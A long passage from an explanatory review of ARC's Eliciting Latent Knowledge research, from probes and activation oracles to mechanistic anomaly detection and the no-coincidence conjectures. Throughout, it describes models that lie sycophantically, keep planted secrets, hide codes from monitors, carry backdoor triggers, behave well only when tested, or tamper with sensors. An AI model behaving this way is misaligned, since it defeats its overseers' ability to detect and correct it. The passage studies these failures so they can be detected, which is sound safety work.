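Mallen and colleagues may have got better transfer partly because they had trained their models to give Alice's correct answers, which could make the truth easier to find. Poulis and colleagues did not train their models this way. They acknowledge that their harder statements are longer, that truth may be stored in ways a linear probe can't read, and that they tested only models with two to nine billion parameters.

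More generally, researchers disagree about how well easy training data prepares models for hard tests. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites work in which easy examples did almost as well as hard ones, and other work in which hard examples were better. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make the techniques look too good, because truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and found no technique that reliably performed well on any of them. Combining techniques helped only partly.

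### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe answers one kind of question, but ARC's reporter is supposed to answer many. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something much closer to such a reporter. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain English in its prompt.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to answer questions about the instructions that the other model received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and give the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then gave the oracles activations from models trained to keep a secret. For models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier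 method that reads a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so this is impressive generalization, but they still failed to identify the secret word about four times out of five.

An oracle can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that text alone. ARC's human simulator does something very similar with the video. Tests with secrets partly avoid this problem because the secret word doesn't appear in the text.

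Oracles may also fail to report information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes this information from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

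Other researchers train explainers without human answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains them to predict a model's behaviour, and anyone can check these predictions by running the model. But that behaviour includes the model's false statements, and an explainer can predict those without revealing the truth.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one model encodes an activation as a short English text and a second model reconstructs the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. As with similar proposals in ARC's contest, the first model could hide a code in its choice of words.

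In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these explanations bring out latent knowledge, reveal that a hint has misled a model, and expose a fabrication that the model didn't mention. Scores on every test rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them. Scores would fall this way if the explanations gradually became more useful for reconstruction and less useful to people, but the decline could have other causes.

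### When training rewards agreement

The closest experimental counterpart to the tie between ARC's two reporters is a small test in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A model with seven billion parameters sees a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and must output whether the answer is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for pointing this out and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values of *s* are spread evenly over this range, their average is

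(0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1,

so honesty and flattery earn the same on average, before some technical adjustments to the reward.

Before training, the model agreed with 47.4% of wrong answers. After ordinary training it agreed with 47.9%, so the tied reward had hardly changed its behaviour. The researchers then trained other copies with a description of how suggestible the evaluator was, and tested them with the description of an evaluator who can't be swayed. These copies agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, but only six of the nine learned to adjust to the description. The other three kept agreeing with users, even though the training runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. This supports ARC's claim that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent will find, at least for a small model and a toy task.

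Larger rewards for pleasing people can make a model's answers depend less on what it knows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how strongly a model's claims depended on the facts it had observed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for user satisfaction reduced the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's beliefs, estimated from multiple-choice questions, did not become similarly confused.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes did not help in this situation. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had been trained on and transferred well among five types of truth, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was much better in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Chat training may therefore make this kind of dishonesty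 harder to detect.

### What planted facts can and cannot settle

A good experiment can show whether a reporter in a particular network imitates a mistaken person. One clear case of imitation refutes the claim that training always produces honest reporters, but no number of honest reporters can establish that a human simulator will never appear. If 3% of reporters were dishonest, researchers who trained 100 of them would still find that all were honest about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Even this calculation applies only to networks like those in the experiment.

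The planted fact may also differ from real knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created the secret-keeping models that the oracles examined. In an earlier draft, they trained some models on little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that methods that read a model's internals looked unrealistically effective, so the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They still warn that secrets that arise during long and varied training may be spread more widely through a network.

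The models' secrets were also not very well hidden. In two of the three settings, methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs succeeded more than 90% of the time, better than any method that read the internals.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the model has a belief to report. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training can make a model output a falsehood almost by reflex, without intending to deceive. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence of real beliefs behind most of them, so a detector that fails on such a model may have had no lie to detect.

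The most serious limitation is that the experimenters know the answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they need known answers to measure success. But a probe that recovers the right sum on one of Bob's questions might report either what the network has worked out or what a competent person would answer. Both descriptions fit every result in the experiment, because the two would differ only on questions that competent people also get wrong.

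The same applies to any fact an experimenter plants. The experiment can rule out a reporter that imitates Bob, but not one that imitates the experimenter, which would score perfectly. ARC's breaker raised the same objection to the trusted operator in the vault.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet but everyone will learn later, such as the result of an experiment that is still running. A reporter that merely imitates today's experts would then make their mistakes. This works only for facts that eventually become known, and a perfect tampering plan would keep the relevant facts hidden.

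### If honest reporters are the usual result

A reader could accept all these limits and still think ARC worries about the wrong cases. Probes trained on easy questions recovered most of the truth from models trained to give false answers, and they did better with more capable models. Oracles generalized to secrets quite unlike their training data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain statements still worked when the statements appeared in a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models.

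Another reason to expect this is that gradient descent tends to fit simple functions first, according to evidence cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. For a model that already has a strong concept of truth, "report the truth" may therefore be a simpler fit to its feedback than "report the truth except where the evaluator errs". In support, the paper cites experiments in which strong models trained by weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes. ARC's counterexample, a predictor whose concepts lie many layers below ours, is compatible with this argument, but such predictors may be rare.

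If the failure is rare, a developer could train several reporters, test them on planted facts and discard the bad ones. Years of work on predictors with arbitrarily large Bayes nets would then do less for safety than better data and better tests. This is a serious argument about how to use researchers' time, and a counterexample cannot refute it, because counterexamples don't show how often the failure happens.

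However, the experiments do not yet support the word "usually". They suggest that networks often contain usable information about what is true, but whether a reporter uses it has depended on the layer, the task and even the random seed. The probes that worked in chat format may track how plausible a statement is rather than what the model believes, a possibility noted in the role-playing paper itself.

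Average scores are also a poor guide to how well a reporter will work when a system searches for plans. Suppose a reporter misses one tampering plan in a thousand, and the search considers 5,000 such plans. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The search also favours plans that look good, as a missed tampering plan would. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark did not test the detectors against this kind of search.

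The optimistic reading makes testable predictions. If capability helps honest reporting, the gap between the two-city and five-city probes should shrink in models much larger than the ones Poulis and colleagues used. If capability mainly helps models understand what their evaluators want to hear, sycophantic lies should become harder for probes to detect. Researchers can't settle this with many of the existing models with planted behaviours, because those are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which, according to *Did you lie?*, now ranks below a recent two-billion-parameter model.

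## Why ARC turned from reporters to mechanistic explanations

The penalties in ARC's 2021 report and the probes in later experiments all produce a reporter, and someone must then check whether it is honest. ARC's top candidate for a solution in 2021 was a different approach, examining why a model's predictions fit together. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how, by late 2022, this had become almost the only approach ARC was working on. According to a later overview of its research, ARC no longer pursues most of the others.

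The new plan, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, starts from the predictor instead of the reporter. ARC wants to explain why the predictor behaves well on the training data, then flag any new input on which the result looks just as good but has a different cause. Filan (2023) introduces an interview with ARC's Mark Xu by asking whether we can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

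### Why the diamond is on the screen

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault has collected many situations in which the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond, and the diamond is there in all of them. These predictions follow a very specific pattern. An image of a diamond consists of millions of pixels, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next.

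One explanation for the pattern is that training made the predictor match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. But the trained weights produce the same output however they came about, so ARC argues that it should also be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and inputs alone. This second explanation, which ARC calls π, depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might model objects as basic things that persist. A more complex one might simulate physics, so that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

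Now the predictor receives a new plan and again expects a diamond on camera. The question is whether this happens for the reason given in π. If π is the explanation about light and atoms, the answers are:

| What happens | Why a diamond appears on camera | Does π apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Light reflects off the same stable atoms | Yes |
| Someone feeds the camera a false image | The false image shows a diamond | No |
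| A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames | The robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way | No |
| A robber swaps it for a copy that is exact down to the last atom | The robber arranged new atoms in the old pattern | No |

No sensor could detect the copy in the last row, but the diamond appears there for a different reason than usual. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them. Here, a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if a robber did something after which the diamond still appeared for the normal reason, we could define that as not stealing it.

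This plan doesn't need gradient descent to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator, so it avoids the bet on training that made the baseline fail. ARC must instead explain whatever predictor training produces and recognize when that explanation no longer applies.

ARC looks for inputs that the model *handles* in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. For example, a burglar in a clown costume is an unusual input, but the lock may still stop him in the usual way. ARC hopes the same method could catch a model that predicts accurately during training only because it needs to survive, and later gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, but later they vary because of its strategy, which is a different mechanism even if it involves the same parts of the network.

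### Three steps

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps:

1. Define formally what counts as an explanation.
2. Find explanations for the important behaviours of a model that are specific enough to separate the real thing from tampering.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a particular explanation.

ARC had some intuition about why the first and third steps should be possible, and expected significant progress on them within six months. It said "there's no simple intuitive story" for why the second should be tractable, and considered that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

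ARC illustrates the second step with a caricature in which a single neuron represents the predictor's belief that a person is standing in front of the camera. Researchers could check that the neuron is on when the predictor expects a face in the picture, and that it turns on in situations where they would expect a person to be there. Finding the neuron would be most of the work. Once they had it, they could also tell a real person from a photograph held up to the lens. ARC doesn't expect to find such a neuron, but thinks the difficulty is the same for more complicated representations. So the plan depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, though ARC doesn't need humans to understand the explanations.

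ARC argues that its second step, finding explanations, becomes a well-posed search problem if the first and third steps succeed. A program could then score any proposed explanation, and researchers could use gradient descent to improve the score. That would be progress, because in 2021 ARC could not even say in general what a correct translation was. This argument is ARC's reply to a sceptic's possible objection that it has merely hidden all of alignment inside the second step. The reply works only if ARC completes the first and third steps.

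### The presumption of independence

For a complicated predictor, ARC doesn't expect anyone to *prove* that the weights make diamonds stay in place. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for something weaker, a *heuristic argument*. Such an argument deduces a best guess from the structure of a problem, and people can revise the guess if somebody notices something new. Its main ingredient is the *presumption of independence*. If we know the averages of two quantities *X* and *Y* but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

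E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] · E[*Y*],

where E stands for the average.

The standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Accounting for this reduces the estimate to almost nothing. For twin primes, the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

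ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this kind of reasoning could matter for safety. Suppose that a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who just ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to see this. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million inputs each, or 3 million in total.

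The shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single secret signal makes all three hold at once, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Anyone who used the shortcut without a good explanation of the model would miss the kind of hidden trigger they were worried about.

To make such reasoning precise, Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It always returns a number, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it receives a complete proof. It should revise the number in response to relevant arguments only. Even a good estimator's guess will sometimes become less accurate after a valid argument. If three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the best guess for their sum is 0. Learning that the first is +1 raises the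 guess to 1, which is further from the true sum if the other two are both −1.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and know of no estimator that has them all. One of their own attempts can produce a negative average for a square, which is impossible. For example, let *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together. Suppose it is 0.9 for *X* and *Y* and also for *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has calculated it for *X* and *Z*. Writing *c* for the missing value,

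E[(*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)²] = 6 − 7.2 + 2*c*.

If the estimator assumes that *X* and *Z* are unrelated and sets *c* to 0, the result is −1.2. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since both are closely related to *Y*, and this gives 0.42. For more complicated relationships, the researchers did not know how to fill the gaps sensibly without an exponential increase in computing time. The first step of the plan is therefore itself a mathematical bet that some precise notion of explanation includes the good arguments and excludes the bad ones.

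### Comparing a new case with the usual reasons

A real model will probably have many reasons to predict that the diamond will look safe. Tampering may be one of them, because the predictor may give it a small probability even if it never occurs in the training data. ARC's proposal for the third step is to treat an explanation as a collection of parts:

1. Choose a threshold ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training behaviour.
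2. Consider every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour. Any of these sets might contain all the good reasons.
3. For a new input, find the set that explains the least of the good-looking result.
4. If that set fails to explain the result, treat the plan as suspicious.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the diamond looks safe in training for four reasons:

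| Reason | Share of the training behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% |
| The lock holds | 9.95% |
| A trapdoor catches the thief | 0.04% |
| Someone alters the camera image | 0.01% |

With ε = 0.02%, a set may leave out the altered image but none of the other reasons. The method then flags a plan that relies on altering the image and accepts one that relies on the trapdoor. With ε = 0.05%, a set may also leave out the trapdoor, so the method flags the trapdoor plan too, even though it is a good plan. With ε = 0.005%, no set may leave out the altered image, so the method accepts the plan that relies on tampering.

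Developers therefore need to know roughly how much of the training behaviour is due to tampering. Their estimate is partly an empirical bet, and they can't check it by watching the videos. They can make the bet safer by collecting data in situations where any tampering would leave obvious traces.

The method also needs limits on how finely it can divide an explanation. If "every case except this one" counted as a set of reasons, that set would explain nearly all of the training behaviour but not the behaviour on a new input, and the method would flag every new input.

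A more serious problem, in ARC's view, is that the method may flag good plans that work for new reasons. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in the training examples, but later a robber comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method may flag the defence just as it flags tampering. That would keep the owner from using the clever plans that were the reason for using the AI.

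ARC hopes to solve this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the robber stays away or the AI stops him, the camera and the plate both give the right reading because the diamond is there. If the robber tampers with both, he produces each reading separately. So one could look for the latest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, instead of asking whether the whole chain of causes is normal. Without tampering, that point is the diamond, however unusual the events that kept it safe. ARC thought this might work for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set the idea aside until it had settled what explanations are.

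False alarms matter less if the aim is to catch a model that betrays its developers, because people can examine each flagged case more closely. ELK can't rely on this closer examination, because its purpose is to judge plans that differ from those in training and that people can't evaluate for themselves.

### Primes and their impostors

Even a perfect definition of a "different reason" would not help if no program could detect the difference efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility using prime numbers.

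The *Fermat test* is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. You pick a random number *a* smaller than *n* and check whether dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves the remainder *a*. A prime always passes, and almost every other number fails within a few tries. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which are not prime but pass for every *a*, for a different reason than primes do. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

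In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good-looking video, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Suppose someone searches for a number that passes the test and has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The search may well return a Carmichael number, just as a search for a plan that produces a good-looking video may return one that tampers with the camera.

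In this case mathematicians can tell the two apart with the *Rabin–Miller test*, which looks for square roots of 1. If we keep only remainders after division by a prime, the only numbers whose square is 1 are 1 and −1. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1), and 561 cannot be prime.

However, there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to this better one automatically, and people knew the Fermat test long before they found the better one in the 1970s. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that works like the Fermat test without anyone having a practical way to find the better test.

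In such a case, the predictor in a sense doesn't "know" whether the diamond is safe, and some people might not count the result as a failure of ELK. ARC still wants to rule it out, because a system that used the predictor to choose its actions could do great harm. The 2021 approaches would also fail in such a case, because a penalty that favours honest answers is useless if gradient descent can't learn to recognize tampering even from perfect labels.

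ARC hoped that *any* two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, which is a mathematical bet. It knew of no counterexample, but took limited comfort from this because the claim covers every possible computation and nobody had defined "distinct" precisely. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

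If the general claim fails, something special about tampering might still make it detectable. Another fallback is to harden the sensors until fooling them is more difficult than protecting the diamond. Hardening the sensors would bring back the empirical bet that the 2021 report avoided by not relying on extra cameras.

### Anomaly detection in 2026

Researchers can build detectors without waiting for a theory. ARC recommended experiments with backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The detector's task is to classify whether the trigger caused the model's output on a given input. ARC considered such problems better research targets than ELK itself, because existing models provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK.

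Results so far are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on models with planted quirks. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from a trusted set of examples on which a model behaves normally. It judges whether a new output comes from the same mechanisms as the trusted ones by using influence functions, which measure how much two examples depend on the same parameters. Such work can produce useful detectors, but detecting planted anomalies doesn't settle what should count as a different mechanism when nobody planted one.

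The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress on that question than it hoped. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

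Winer lists it as an optional ingredient. As of 2026, ARC hopes to watch a model's training, record structure as it appears, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The three-event calculation is a small-scale version of this procedure.

But the procedure needs a definition of catastrophe. If the definition were "the camera shows an empty pedestal", a perfect tampering plan would be rated completely safe. So ARC can do without anomaly detection only if it has another way to specify a good outcome, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. For ELK, the third step of the 2022 plan is still an additional bet, and nobody can test it until somebody states it precisely.

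Christiano still expects explanations to help developers base a model's training on the causes of what they observe, but he says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, he says he is convinced that good explanations would transform alignment, though he doesn't think this should be obvious to his readers. He writes that the plan's success rests primarily on the mathematical bet that good explanations always exist and the bet that finding them for neural networks is tractable.

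## The bet that every regularity in a computation has an explanation

Mathematicians often feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. In an article in *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers attributed this confidence to the *no-coincidence principle*, the idea that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. It would be such a coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%. Nobody sees any sign of a reason for this, let alone one that would leave no trace in the first million digits, so mathematicians conclude that it doesn't happen.

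ARC extends this principle to everything computers do, betting that good explanations always exist. A trained network predicts far better than one with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about the weights explained it.

Such a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

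### A conjecture about random circuits

The principle is too vague to be true or false until someone defines "coincidence" and "reason". In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center proposed definitions for one kind of computation, *reversible circuits*. These circuits turn a string of bits into another string of the same length, and the input can always be recovered from the output.

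Neyman's circuits take 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros too. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance that there are none is

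(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for *n* = 10. Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, and anyone who looks at the circuit can see why.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a checking program *V* that reads a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the length of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

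1. For every *C* with property *P*, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes *V* accept.

The advice π serves as the reason. It has to point out structure that makes the property unsurprising, but it doesn't have to prove that *C* has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. The chance that it has the property is then about 1/e, or 37%. *V* has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property, and may be unable to tell them from the rest. So *V* can accept any circuit of this kind once π identifies the untouched bits.

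If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever no input makes a circuit do a certain thing, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists and ARC think NP = coNP is false. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher says that many theoretical computer scientists think the 99% version is false too.

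Neyman chose this property after some failures. He first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit almost always give a constant output, so a constant output isn't surprising, and *V* would not need advice because it could try the circuit on a few random inputs. With reversible circuits, *V* would need about 2ⁿ tries to find an input that violates the property he chose, which is infeasible for large *n*.

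ARC also tried the principle on random graphs, where the coincidence was an enormous number of triangles. The researchers proved the principle for graphs but concluded that they were too simple to be interesting. When they generated small reversible circuits with property *P*, the reason the circuits had it was obvious. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the conjecture concerns what happens as circuits grow. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This gives sceptics more ways to challenge it, because refuting a stronger version would refute either the original conjecture or the assumption.

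### What a network without structure looks like

A similar conjecture for neural networks needs a baseline for how a network behaves when its weights contain no structure. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) studied this in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They worked out when a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, meaning that its outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

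The answer depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Take two inputs that are uncorrelated when they enter a layer. After the layer, their correlation is

(average of σ(*z*))² / (average of σ(*z*)²),

where *z* follows the standard bell curve. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For ReLU the formula gives 1/π, or about 0.32. After two more layers the correlation has risen to 0.49 and then 0.60, and it keeps approaching 1, so a deep ReLU network treats all inputs almost alike. The function tanh is as often negative as positive, so its average is 0 and correlations die out from layer to layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU has the same effect. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, under a standard approximation for wide networks, that outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has an average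 of 0.

They then propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. This version needs a repair. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 1/e of random networks, or 37%, have the property. No *V* can accept all of those and reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the output numbers would fix this, because the share would fall to about e^(−2^(*n*/2)).

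Even then, the baseline is less secure for networks than for reversible circuits. Other researchers have shown that the outputs of random reversible circuits are independent up to an exponentially small error, but Dunbar and Aaronson establish only a polynomially small error for networks. They say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They write that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

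### The matching sampling principle

Property *P* is either true or false, but ARC needs numbers, such as the probability that a model causes a catastrophe. The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that an estimator working from the model's structure can estimate such numbers at least as well as averaging over random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

Let *M* be an architecture, such as a network with a certain number of layers, and let θ be its parameters. The network's output on input *x* is a single number, *M*_θ(*x*). If we estimate the mean output by averaging over 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, Var[*M*_θ(*x*)]. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs.

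In ARC's first attempt at stating the principle, every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every choice of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. For every ε > 0, three things must hold:

1. *G*(θ, π, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. (*G*(θ, π, ε) − E[*M*_θ(*x*)])² ≤ ε² · Var[*M*_θ(*x*)].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

This version has a trivial solution. The explanation can be the number E[*M*_θ(*x*)], which *G* can copy without any other information about the network.

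ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now receives two inputs, a context *c* and the rest, *x*. *G* has to estimate the average over *x* for a context that is drawn at random and that π can't anticipate. The second condition becomes a bound on the average error over contexts:

E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_*c*[Var_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

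In the SmartVault, *c* might be a sequence of actions, and *x* might be everything the actions leave to chance. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the network's parameters. To do well, π has to contain something that helps with contexts in general.

ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because a context *c* could be any computer program for the network to run. Since π can't depend on *c*, the estimator would have to be accurate on even the most baffling programs without help specific to them.

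The explanation π may also contain claims that *G* can't check. Suppose someone tried a huge number of parameter settings and kept the one with the most unusual average. The only explanation may be that someone selected this θ for its unusual average, and ARC allows π to include that claim. An estimator that had to verify such claims could take longer by a factor of the length of θ. Because a selection process can count as a reason, the principle is easier to satisfy than readers might expect if they think of π as a description of the network's inner workings.

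Nothing in this version guarantees that anyone can find π. ARC has another version for that, which belongs to the bet on cost.

### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would again be trivial, because *G* could just run the network on random inputs. The principle's content therefore depends entirely on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no formal definition of the term.

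ARC explains the idea with an example. A circuit takes *n* bits and outputs a number. A crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and π adds nothing to this. *G* runs the circuit on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who relied on sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must return

100/2ⁿ,

which for *n* = 100 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. It knows that the output is 1 for those 100 inputs, but has no structural reason to think that the others are similar.

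If the circuit outputs 1 every time, this estimate is badly wrong. ARC answers that such a circuit must have a short explanation, and that *G* should output 1 only after reading that explanation. ARC is this strict because sampling would also give a perfect score to a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it.

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center offers the working rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not infer that they are correlated in general. It may use randomness to choose what to examine, as long as it doesn't treat what it has examined as representative.

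Winer illustrates this with the Liouville function λ, which is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 values of 1 and 480 of −1. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that both values are equally common and that one number's value doesn't help predict another's. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is around 0.00003 in size, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

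Winer treats the assumption that the values are unrelated as unproved and notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ over the numbers up to *N* grows hardly faster than √*N*, as it would for coin flips. The proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, but the informal reason to expect the result is simply that nothing seems to tie the values together.

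### How an estimator could keep up with sampling

Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100 input bits, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a mechanistic estimator can find this difference too, even though it never generalizes from examples, and distinguishes two possible causes.

The circuit may have structure that the simple argument missed. Take the tiny circuit

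(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃).

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The correct figure is 1/8, because both brackets contain *x*₂ and only three bits have to be 1. Given an explanation that includes the shared bit, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

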